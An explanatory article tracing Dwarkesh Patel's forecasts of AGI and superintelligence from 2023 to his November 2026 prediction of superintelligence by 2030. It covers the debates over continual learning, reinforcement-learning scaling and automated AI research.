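# Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 shift to expecting superintelligence by 2030

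## What Patel said in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster and essayist who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, which features long interviews about artificial intelligence, science and history. He started it in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. Heads of large technology companies have appeared on it, but much of its audience comes for technical conversations with people who build AI systems. In *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), written for TIME's list of the hundred most influential people in AI, Tharin Pillay called the show "vital listening" for those working on the technology. In September 2026, Patel released *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, and *Noam Brown* (2026), which is partly about what recent advances in mathematics imply for AI research.

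Patel's change of mind drew attention partly because he had been a prominent voice for longer timelines, meaning later dates for very capable AI. His June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, is listed first among the most popular posts on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. Within a week of Patel announcing the change, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered it in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), alongside new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

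Patel announced the change on 13 November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, subtitled "Why I now expect superintelligence by 2030". He thanks Max Farrens, Gabe Fried and Thomas Larsen for working with him on significant parts of the research and writing. Farrens, his general manager, joined him again on 24 November to answer critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

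### The claims and the terms

Patel thinks automated AI researchers, meaning AIs as good as the best humans at AI research, are a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. Once such AIs do the research, he expects a great deal of progress within a single year. Soon after that, "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year", he expects superintelligence, by which he means AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". He calls this a wild claim, and says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away.

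Other writers use a stricter definition of superintelligence. Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), uses the word for systems that greatly outperform the most capable people in almost every kind of mental work. An AI that only ever matched the best chemist, barrister and historian would be partway to meeting Patel's definition but would not meet Williams's. Dates from different forecasters are therefore comparable only after accounting for differences in definition.

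Patel sets a lower bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI) than for superintelligence. In a December 2025 essay, he used the term to mean AI that can completely automate about 95% of knowledge-work jobs. A system could meet this demanding standard by doing ordinary jobs competently, without matching the best expert in any of them.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AIs build better AIs, which then do the same work better or faster. Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the most dramatic version, an intelligence explosion in which each gain in ability shortens the wait for the next, until progress is nearly instantaneous. The process could also run for a while and fade, if each improvement made the next one harder to find. Patel's forecast requires the process to fit several years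 of progress into one, but not to be as abrupt as in Good's version.

All three parts of the forecast concern what AIs will be able to do, not how quickly they would then change the economy. Williams therefore lists rapid transformation of the world as a separate claim. Mowshowitz also distinguishes the time until a system with given abilities exists from the time until it has some effect on the physical world.

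### What "by 2030" means

On a rough calculation, 2030 lies near the slow end of the path Patel describes, and 2027 at the very fast end. If "a couple of years" means two, counting from November 2026, the automated researcher arrives in late 2028 and the year of compressed progress ends in late 2029. "By 2030" could mean before the year begins, which leaves about seven weeks to spare, or before it ends, which leaves a little over a year. At the fast end, an automated researcher in January 2027 followed by a full year of compressed progress leads to January 2028, so superintelligence in 2027 would have to arrive before the compressed year was over.

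Neither year is a median, the date by which a forecaster thinks the event has an even chance of having happened. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 presumably thinks it more likely than not by then, so their median is 2030 or earlier, but the exact date is unknown. For example, a forecaster who gives 15% by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2028 and 75% by the end of 2030 could write Patel's sentence word for word, and so could one who gives 5%, 30% and 55% for the same dates.

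A forecaster's probability for a given date is also different from their median. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted, the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that a runaway feedback loop in AI research happens within three years, yet his median for full automation is 2040. Christiano, interviewed by Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026), gives about one chance in three of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Based on that figure alone, his median could be 2028 or much later.

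Patel gives no percentage when he states his claim, in either the essay or the follow-up. At the start of both interviews he asks his guests for their odds but doesn't offer his own. His words support at most "more likely than not" for 2030 and "plausible" for 2027, so a figure such as a 70% chance by 2030 would be someone else's estimate. Mowshowitz, whose own timelines are short, worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario rather than a possibility. Patel does not describe 2027 that way, though a hurried reader might think he does.

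### How developers train a language model

Patel's argument depends on how AI developers measure their own progress, which is easier to understand with some knowledge of how they build language models, the kind of system behind OpenAI's GPT series. A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

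Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. Software runs the model over an enormous collection of text, checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss is about 1.39 at *p* = 1/4, about 0.69 at *p* = 1/2, and zero for a perfect prediction.

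Because a model can memorise the text it trains on, researchers also measure its loss on text they kept out of training. This held-out loss is a proxy metric for general ability, which is harder to measure. It works because predicting the next line of a physics textbook or a court judgment takes some grasp of physics or law. Patel calls held-out loss the basis of progress in pretraining.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is not yet much good at working through hard problems. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning, and the form that matters most here rewards verifiable outcomes, such as a program passing a series of tests. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a checker marks each one, so nobody has to read them individually. The training software then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

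The method suits verifiable domains, where checking an answer is easy and reliable. It works much less well where quality is a matter of taste, but its benefits can spread beyond verifiable domains. Patel recalls that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, began with school mathematics and simple coding problems and are now useful in many other fields.

### The argument in four links

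The case for the forecast runs as follows.

1. AI already speeds up AI research. Patel begins with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, which concluded after three months inside Anthropic that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier, probably for the most part because of AI.
2. Mathematics shows how fast a checkable field can fall. In Patel's telling, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list that carry a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours.
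3. AI research is checkable enough for something similar to happen there. A laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and it can run the recipe and measure the result.
4. An automated AI researcher soon yields general ability. Better learning methods carry over from one task to many, so an AI with narrow skills could build successors whose skills are broad.

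A reader could accept the first two of these points and still reject the forecast. They are observations about the present, and people can dispute the size and cause of what is happening but not that something is happening. The forecast depends on two inferences: that AI research is like mathematics in the respect that matters, and that skill at research turns into skill at everything else. If someone gives the first inference a 70% chance of being right, and the second a 70% chance if the first holds, the chance that both are right is 49%, before any allowance for delays. Patel has not said how confident he is, which matters because someone can be fairly confident in each inference and still think the forecast is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

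Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer of METR's report and largely endorsed it, observes in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that the report concerns the automation of AI research and does not support the further step to superintelligence. People with long timelines usually dispute that step. They think that even a superb AI researcher would lack data from fields outside AI, and that better training methods would not shorten the time needed to collect it. So the speed-up measured inside Anthropic, however large, should change such a sceptic's estimate of when AI research will be automated, but barely change their view of what happens after that.

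### What he concedes about current AI

Patel does not have a high opinion of the AI on sale today, and his argument does not require one. In a comment under the essay, a reader named Jim asked whether Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI every day. Jim said that he did, and that he was seeing nothing like what the essay describes. In the follow-up, Patel mostly agrees, saying that current AIs are worse than humans at almost everything. He roughly estimates that information technology makes up 1% of the economy and that well-scoped coding tasks are a small fraction of information technology.

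He also says the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work is "totally wrong". He says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor", and that for a year and a half he has been among the main people arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

Patel expects AI to reach or pass human level first in areas where it has plenty of checkable proxies to train on, and he counts AI research among those areas. He would therefore predict that the software still disappoints in an office in 2026. By this reasoning, Jim's experience is weaker evidence against the forecast than it looks, because an automated researcher could be close even while office software disappoints.

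The concession makes the argument depend more on its last step. Patel imagines one year bringing as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. He says that within a year of a system like GPT-7 or GPT-8, there would be AIs that are generally capable in the way humans are, and on track to become better than humans at everything soon afterwards. This is a little more cautious than predicting superintelligence within that year, and it matches the essay's "soon thereafter". But he describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence too, even though it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. After all that progress, GPT-6 still can't edit his videos, and he expects the same amount of progress again to produce a system that can do the whole range of human work.

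## His earlier forecasts, 2023 to mid-2026

Before November 2026, Patel had been forecasting AI progress for almost three years, but he seldom forecast the same thing twice. Some of his dates were for AGI, which he defined a little differently each time, and others were for particular jobs that an AI might do. He expressed his confidence as a percentage, as even odds, or only in a phrase. He gave a year for superintelligence only in passing.

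### 70% by 2040

Patel published the earliest of these forecasts on 26 December 2023, in *Will scaling work?* It is a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic, about whether language models will keep getting more capable as developers train them with more data and computing power, known as scaling. At the end, Patel gave his own "tentative probabilities". He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, "will get us to AGI by 2040", and a 30% chance that "the skeptic is right" and language models are a dead end.

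He did not formally define AGI, but he opened the essay with AIs that could "automate most cognitive labor and speed up further AI progress", and thought they might come by 2040 "or much sooner". The two percentages add up to 100, so they don't allow for scaling succeeding in 2050, or for a quite different method producing AGI first. The 70% therefore reflects his confidence that scaling would succeed by 2040, and gives little indication of the year he thought most likely.

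The two characters disagree mostly about data. Skeptic extrapolates that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need about 100,000 times more good text than developers seemed to have. Models would have to generate their own practice material to fill the gap, and nobody had shown publicly that this worked. Believer replies that it becomes feasible once a model can solve a hard problem one time in a hundred, because developers can then reward the successes and make them more common. Patel himself agreed that a great deal depended on whether this would work. OpenAI then used roughly the method Believer had described to train o1, the reasoning model it released in late 2024, and it worked. This considerably weakened one of the main doubts behind the 30% before Patel next wrote at length about the future of AI.

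### Open questions in April 2025

On 21 April 2025, in *Questions about the Future of AI*, Patel (2025) set out some 6,000 words of questions and considerations but made no dated forecast of his own. He asked whether an AI competent at research engineering could produce a jump as large as that from BERT to GPT-4.5 "in just one year". Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, so he was asking whether more than six years of progress could happen in one. His November 2026 forecast depends on something very similar, since about six years also separate GPT-3 from GPT-6. In April 2025, however, the only answer he offered was a case against, for which he referred readers to his interview with Ege Erdil and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu.

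He also asked what people would learn about intelligence from when AGI arrived. If it took decades, he wrote, they would have learned that transfer learning, where skill at one task carries over to others, "isn't that powerful". In retrospect, today's models would look like AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, which was an early sign that AGI was possible but not an early version of it. On this view, anyone who becomes more confident that skills transfer has a reason to expect AGI sooner.

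### Two even bets in June 2025

Six weeks later, Patel (2025) did give dates, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He described his probability distributions as "super wide" and named two milestones on which he would take a 50/50 bet.

For 2028 he chose an AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish "as well as a competent general manager could in a week". It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, fill out the form and send it to the tax authority. He was betting against Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers who had told him to expect this by the end of 2026.

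His milestone for 2032 was an AI that learns on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would. He thought companies got so little ordinary work out of AI mainly because it lacked this ability.

Patel supported both dates by analogy with the history of OpenAI's models. He thought that AI for operating a computer was about where language models had been at the time of GPT-2, and that AI able to do a business's taxes would be the equivalent of GPT-4. Four years separated those two models, which would point to 2029. He noted that computer use had much less training data, but that the world had more computing power and more AI researchers than before, so these differences might "even out". He saw no obvious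 way to build AI that learns on the job, but GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier, and another seven years seemed long enough for someone to find a way. This reasoning is a sensible way to get a rough date, but it would have supported 2030 or 2035 about as well as 2032.

Some readers who expected AI to advance faster noticed how close his dates were to theirs. One of them, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds itself up within a few years, commented under Patel's essay that the two agreed to within a year on the tax milestone. Their one serious disagreement was over learning on the job. The commenter expected it at the end of 2028, because AIs would be speeding up research so much by then that an innovation that seemed to belong in 2032 would arrive in late 2028. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose median for "things going crazy" was also about 2032,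 likewise thought that fully automated AI research would probably come before AIs matched the best humans at learning on the job.

When Patel forecast 2032, he in effect assumed that people would still be doing the research at roughly the usual pace. He has since dropped that assumption, which explains much of the difference between his June 2025 and November 2026 forecasts.

### The 60% figure

Soon after the June essay, Ryan Sean Adams and Josh Kale interviewed Patel on the Limitless podcast (*Dwarkesh Patel: The Scaling Era of AI is Here*, 2025). The hosts quoted a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 from his book *The Scaling Era*, and Patel explained the figure without correcting it. He cited the abilities that models still lacked and a general sense that progress takes longer than people expect. He also thought it partly fair to keep raising the standard for AGI. Models had passed the Turing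 test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and still weren't AGI, so the old definitions must have left something out.

This means he was slightly less confident about 2040 than in 2023, when he gave 70%, even though the data problem had eased. The drop is small, and he may not have had quite the same milestone in mind. But his main worry had changed from models running out of data to learn from, in 2023, to models missing some ability that more data and computing power might not supply, in 2025.

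Elsewhere in the interview he sounded more bullish than the 60% suggests. He thought AGI was likely "within the next decade", and his working definition was the automation of all white-collar work, or perhaps 90% of what people do at a desk. When the hosts brought up 2032, he called it "very close" and put his own timelines slightly later. He also found it "extremely plausible" that within ten years there would be what he calls a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, in which copies of one AI do jobs across the economy and pool what they learn. He said people had read too much into the title of the June essay. He had been arguing with those who expected AGI in two years, but he thought the wider world was badly underestimating it.

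### "This decade or bust"

In the June essay, Patel called his probability distribution for when AGI will arrive "very lognormal", meaning that the chance per year peaks early and then trails off over a long time. He summed it up as "either this decade or bust".

His reason was computing power. For about a decade, developers had increased the compute used to train the leading models more than fourfold a year, enough to multiply it about a million times over ten years. Patel argued that this growth could not continue after 2030, because developers would run short of chips and electricity, and training would take up too large a share of the economy. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where researchers would already have made the easiest discoveries. In the Limitless interview he gave an earlier date, saying that if scaling was going to deliver AGI "it has to work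 by 2028".

A rough calculation from numbers in the 2023 essay gives nearly the same deadline. Patel's Believer reckons that developers could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 before spending 1% of world output on it. If compute grows fourfold a year, that takes about 6.6 years, or until late 2029 counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. Believer also mentions that British railway investment peaked at 7% of national output in 1847. Even if the world spent that share on a single training run, it would buy only another sevenfold increase, or about seventeen months of growth at the old rate. Cheaper chips would let the growth continue somewhat longer.

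The following numbers are illustrative, not Patel's own. Suppose each doubling of training compute brings roughly the same chance of reaching AGI. Fourfold yearly growth means two doublings a year. If growth fell to 30% a year after 2030, there would be about 0.38 doublings a year, roughly a fifth as many, so a 10% yearly chance of AGI would fall to about 2%. The first two rows of the table compare a constant yearly chance with one that falls this way. In the last row, the chance also falls this way but starts slightly higher.

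| Chance of AGI in each year from 2026, if it has not yet arrived | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 | Year the total passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 41% | 65% | 79% | 2032 |
| 10% to 2030, then 2% | 41% | 47% | 52% | 2039 |
| 14% to 2030, then 2% | 53% | 57% | 62% | 2030 |

The slowdown moves the median from 2032 to 2039 without changing the odds for this decade. It also makes the median very sensitive to the yearly chance of AGI before 2030. Raising that chance from 10% to 14% brings the median forward by nine years, although the chance of AGI by 2030 rises only from 41% to 53%. A forecaster who thinks as Patel did in 2025 can therefore go from "probably the late 2030s" to "probably by 2030" after a fairly modest change of mind about the next few years.

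The argument about chips and power is stronger than the argument about algorithms. Spending can't quadruple every year for long, but how fast algorithms improve depends on how much good research people or machines do. Patel's expectation of a slump after 2030 assumed that AI would not be doing most of that research by then. If automated researchers arrive while compute is still growing quickly, as he now expects, algorithmic progress could speed up when he had expected it to slow down.

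### "The next decade or two"

By 2 December 2025, Patel's dates for AGI had moved later. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a repost of the essay he published that day, he described actual AGI as billions of human-like intelligences on servers, able to copy themselves and merge what they learn. He expected it "in the next decade or two", which means between 2035 and 2045. The essay also set the 95% bar for AGI.

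He thought AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. But he thought human-level learning "may take another 5 to 10 years", which meant between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. That range includes 2032, the even-odds date he had given in June, so his forecast on this point had hardly changed.

He had changed his mind about what would happen once AI could learn on the job. In June he had written that such an AI might effectively become a superintelligence "quite rapidly", even without further improvements in algorithms. In December he expected the ability to arrive in stages, with competitors soon copying each advance. He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot from their work, but the millionth would see little that the others had missed.

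He also expected that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be starting to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but would not have automated all knowledge work. He imagined himself saying then that AGI still needed "X, Y, and Z". He had noticed that models became more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted, and he was betting that this pattern would continue.

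### From January to August 2026

The main evidence for Patel's forecast in the first months of 2026 is his own memory. He remembers expecting superintelligence to take "at least" the "better part of a decade". If that means seven or eight years, he expected it no earlier than 2033 or 2034.

This is compatible with his December 2025 essay only if the emphasis is on "at least". In the essay, the early end of his range for AGI was 2035, and superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. Judging by that essay, his forecast changed, if anything, more than he remembers.

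On 25 August 2026 he interviewed Dylan Patel (no relation), the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wanted to understand "where the crazy future ends up within a few years", and they discussed how AI laboratories were moving computing power from running models for customers to research and development. He evidently expected a great deal to happen soon, but that isn't a forecast of superintelligence. The interview also isn't good evidence of his old view, because it took place during the three months before 13 November, when he says he changed his mind.

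In his April 2025 list, Patel raised but did not answer a question relevant to a change this quick. He asked "how much should you update on the most recent compelling story you've heard?" when the field is so murky that a clever person can always come up with a new consideration.

### How far he moved

Subtracting one year from another doesn't give the size of the shift, because the forecasts are for different milestones. The November forecast of superintelligence by 2030 is ten years earlier than the 2040 date for AGI in his book, two years earlier than his 2032 date for learning on the job, and two years later than his 2028 date for the tax task. The last comparison would make him more pessimistic than before. The forecasts also carry different probabilities. He gave 2032 as an even bet but put 60% or 70% on AGI by 2040, so his median for AGI was presumably earlier than 2040.

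In December 2025, Patel thought that AI in 2030 would still fall short of automating all knowledge work. He now expects superintelligence by then, so he has reversed his view of what is most likely. But he already thought superintelligence was possible this decade. In June 2025 he called superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome", worth preparing for.

His own milestones did not arrive early, so they do not explain his change of mind either. The AI video editor he described in June 2025 still does not exist, as he said in November 2026.

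| When he said it | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | AGI: AI that can automate most cognitive labour | 70% by 2040 |
| 2025, in *The Scaling Era*, as quoted by Limitless | AGI | 60% by 2040 |
| June 2025 | Doing a small business's taxes from start to finish | Even odds by 2028 |
| June 2025 | Learning on the job like a human, in any white-collar work | Even odds by 2032 |
| June 2025 | Superintelligence | "Totally plausible" in 2028 |
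| Mid-2025, on Limitless | AGI: all white-collar work, or perhaps 90% of desk work | Likely within a decade |
| Mid-2025, on Limitless | Broadly deployed intelligence explosion | "Extremely plausible" within ten years |
| December 2025 | A product that its maker calls continual learning | Probably in 2026 |
| December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps another 5 to 10 years |
| December 2025 | Automation of all knowledge work | Not by 2030 |
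| December 2025 | AGI: complete automation of 95% of knowledge-work jobs | "In the next decade or two" |
| Early 2026, as he recalled it in November | Superintelligence | Probably "at least the better part of a decade" away |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence: at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |

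## The obstacle he stressed before, that models do not learn on the job

For most of 2025, Patel expected AGI later than many of his guests did, mainly because language models do not get better at a job by doing it. He knew this partly from trying to use them himself. By June 2025 he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and write essays with him passage by passage. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they ought to suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten, which he found impressive, but he had no good way of getting from five to eight. He could keep adjusting the instructions, but that produced far less improvement than he saw in his employees.

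On the Dwarkesh Podcast website that month, he compared the problem to teaching the saxophone. A child blows into the instrument, listens to the sound and adjusts. If the teacher instead sent each pupil away after the first mistake, wrote down what had gone wrong, and had the next pupil play Charlie Parker from the notes, nobody would learn, however good the notes became. Patel thought this was the only way users could teach a language model anything.

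### Why a model starts each task afresh

Developers adjust a model's weights during training and normally stop changing them before release. While someone uses the model, it can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, which holds the conversation so far. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the model doesn't carry what it picked up into the next conversation. Software can save notes and insert them later, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* treats that as looking things up and keeps the term continual learning for changes to the weights. Patel's own test concerned results. He asked whether an AI video editor would be as good as a human one after six months, and a system that relied on notes would pass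 if they worked well enough.

He doubted that they would. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first four paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote them, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had picked up about his style when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compresses long sessions into a summary, and he found that it would often undo an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary left out the reason for the change. He expected summaries to fail more often outside software, where workers write down less of what they know.

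Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), thought that much of this came down to effort. Patel could start each session with a set of his past edits, and a programmer could record the reason for an improvement in a comment beside the code, where the model would see it before deleting anything. Unlike the saxophone teacher, someone teaching a language model can give it millions of words of notes and restart it from the same state as many times as necessary. These are good answers to the particular complaints, but they rely on someone noticing in advance what the model will need to know, and Patel valued his editors because they noticed such things themselves.

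Further training was another possible remedy, but Patel objected that he would have to build a separate practice environment for each small part of an editor's work. A smarter model might turn general feedback into exercises for itself, but he thought this sounded very hard. Greenblatt, whose reply Mowshowitz reprinted, disagreed about how people learn. He thought workers mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. In his view, AIs judged their own work less reliably than people and learned less from each attempt, but these were differences of degree and were shrinking. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for the podcast tasks, but nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature.

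Trenton Bricken had told Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that if progress did stop, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He expected models to do many parts of a job tolerably, but he thought employers would still need a person who could learn the rest.

### The biologist's slides

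Patel's best example came from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist who expected AGI to take a long time. When asked what AI would struggle with, the biologist described recent work in which she looked at slides and decided whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembled one. The AI researcher answered that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that".

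Patel did not dispute that they could, but he argued in December 2025 that it would not be worth doing. Someone would have to gather images, get an expert to label them, and train and check a classifier, all for the way one laboratory prepares its slides. The next laboratory would need its own version, and so would the next small task in the same laboratory. A new colleague, by contrast, would learn from the biologist's corrections. Patel thought that no fixed set of skills could automate even one job, because people do a hundred things a day that depend on judgment and local knowledge, and these tasks change from day to day.

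If, hypothetically, the classifier costs $20,000 and saves the biologist 40 hours a year at $60 an hour, it takes more than eight years to pay for itself, and the laboratory will probably have changed its methods by then. If an AI can build the classifier for $200, it pays for itself in a month. Patel's example therefore depends on custom training staying expensive. If an AI could cheaply set up and run such training for each unfamiliar task, the biologist might not care that it still did not learn as people do. But someone who can recognize a macrophage on her slides would still have to supply the labels, and for rare or subtle cases a classifier may need far more of them than a colleague would.

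### What the companies' spending implied

In the same essay, Patel applied the argument to the AI companies. A whole supply chain had grown up to build practice environments in which reinforcement learning could teach a model to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People do not need to be trained in advance on every program they might use. He argued that if models would soon learn on the job, all this training was pointless, and if they would not, AGI was not close. He was puzzled by people who expected AGI soon but were enthusiastic about the training.

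Patel quoted Beren Millidge, who saw a large-scale return to expert systems, older programs in which engineers wrote specialists' knowledge as rules. Companies were spending billions of dollars on doctors and PhDs to write questions and worked answers for models to imitate. Millidge took this as a sign that the models lacked the core learning ability an AGI needs, and he lengthened his timelines slightly. Patel saw the same problem in robotics. People quickly learn to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware is good enough. But developers still had to collect data in a thousand homes on picking up dishes and folding laundry, because they had no algorithm that learned the way the human operators did.

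The spending is weaker evidence than Patel claimed. A skill that earns back its cost within a year is worth training into a model, even if the company expects a human-like learner in two or three years. The purchases are therefore some evidence of what companies expected from their next few models, but very little evidence about 2030. Patel considered the related reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy relearn it for every customer. He accepted this for browsers and terminals, but answered that most jobs need skills specific to one company. But if training in common skills makes sense even when models can learn on the job, then companies doing it can't show that such learning is far off.

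The training might also lead to the ability he thought was missing. In a comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), a reader suggested that practice in enough different environments could give models a general ability to act, much as pretraining had given them common sense. An agent trained this way would work things out as it went in a new situation, taking notes.

### Low revenue as a sign of missing ability

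People who expect AGI soon often say AI has had little effect on most businesses because firms are slow to adopt new technology. Patel called this "cope". Knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the AI companies' revenue about four orders of magnitude lower, which would be a few billion. He thought employers would be spending trillions on the models if they could do the work.

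Patel borrowed a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy right away, without waiting for firms to reorganise, and that an AGI could do whatever they do. Patel thought an AGI would fit in even more easily, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and absorb what other copies had learned there. Hiring a person is also risky because good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones, but an employer who has tried one copy of a model knows what the next will be like.

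This is a convincing argument that the models of 2025 were not AGI, but few people with short timelines claimed that they were. It is a poor guide to how far away AGI was because, as Patel wrote elsewhere in the essay, the value of knowledge work is concentrated in the best people. He wrote that top AI researchers were worth billions to Mark Zuckerberg, while the least able workers add almost nothing. Copies of one model, however, are all about equally good. A model's revenue could therefore stay low even after it overtook the median worker, then jump enormously once it matched the best.

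Two replies to the June essay questioned whether AI has to resemble an employee. A commenter named Rohit, also quoted by Mowshowitz, asked whether companies could gain as much by changing their workflows to suit the labour AI provides. Mowshowitz expected them to do this even if models never learned on the job. He also pointed out how much firms and societies invest in training people. An American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and, by his count, four years of residency. Hardly anyone had put comparable effort into fitting an AI to one role, which made sense while a better model was always a few months away. If progress stalled, more companies would find the effort worthwhile.

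### Reinforcement learning without a trend line

Patel also thought that people were using the success of pretraining to justify optimism about reinforcement learning. In pretraining, loss falls along a power law as computing power grows by many factors of ten. He knew of no well-fitted public trend of this kind for reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes. The philosopher Toby Ord made the best attempt to work one out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), and estimated that companies would need about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute to get a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next.

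Ord began with two charts that OpenAI had published showing the accuracy of its reasoning model o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. When the model used 100 times more compute to think about its answers, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning, accuracy rose only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training would take 10,000 times more compute. Results from o1's successor, o3, were roughly consistent with this.

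He then needed a way to convert between this and pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had taken about 100 times more pretraining compute, and two earlier estimates suggested that matching such a step with longer thinking takes about 1,000 times more thinking compute. For the same gain, reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many factors of ten as thinking compute, so three factors of ten become six, or about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

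Ord reckoned that companies had already made one increase of about that size, at little cost because they started from almost nothing. Reinforcement learning had added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. For another millionfold increase, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 processors it used to train Grok 4 with five data centres as large as the original, and use five years of the world's electricity.

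The estimate is very rough. OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axes, the slopes come mainly from one company's models on one kind of test, and small errors in the slopes change the result greatly. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many factors of ten instead of twice as many, the million would shrink to about 30,000. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin and says the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The calculation also assumes that training methods stay as they were in 2025. Ord allowed for one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ran out. GPT-6 may have been that jump, or it may be evidence that he was too pessimistic, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell without knowing how much compute went into each stage of training.

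### His objection to the automated researcher

People who expected a takeoff within five years replied that reinforcement learning only had to produce a superhuman AI researcher, not a good consultant or biologist. A million copies of this "automated Ilya", named after the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, could then, they said, work out how to make AIs learn efficiently from experience.

Patel thought it "super implausible" that a system without "the basic learning capabilities that children have" would find the algorithm for AGI, which people had been seeking for most of a century. The idea reminded him of the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale and plans to make it up in volume. He added that the companies did not behave as if they believed it, since they were teaching models to make PowerPoint slides, a skill nobody needs to teach a model in order to automate a researcher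 like Sutskever.

The remark about PowerPoint is easy to answer, because a company can sell consulting skills to pay for its research. The main objection is stronger, because research depends heavily on learning from experience. Scientists spend months finding out which ideas fail and use that to choose the next one, and a million copies of a model that each forget their failed experiments might keep repeating them. But Patel was treating designing a good learning algorithm and being a good learner as the same ability. A system that isn't a good learner might still design such an algorithm with notes, very fast experiments and a great deal of computing power.

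The reader who commented under the December essay added numbers to an argument Patel had already encountered in June, that AIs "just have to accelerate the usual process" of research. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the normal pace, and within a few years AIs do nearly all the coding and help a good deal with analysing experiments, the remaining 5 to 15 years might shrink to one to three. Human researchers would supply whatever learning ability the AIs lacked.

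This replaces a philosophical puzzle with something people can measure, which is how much AIs that learn poorly speed up the people they work with. The reader's figures imply a fivefold speed-up, which would be hard to achieve. If just a fifth of the work, such as choosing directions or waiting for experiments to run, went no faster than before, the whole would go five times faster only if the rest took no time.

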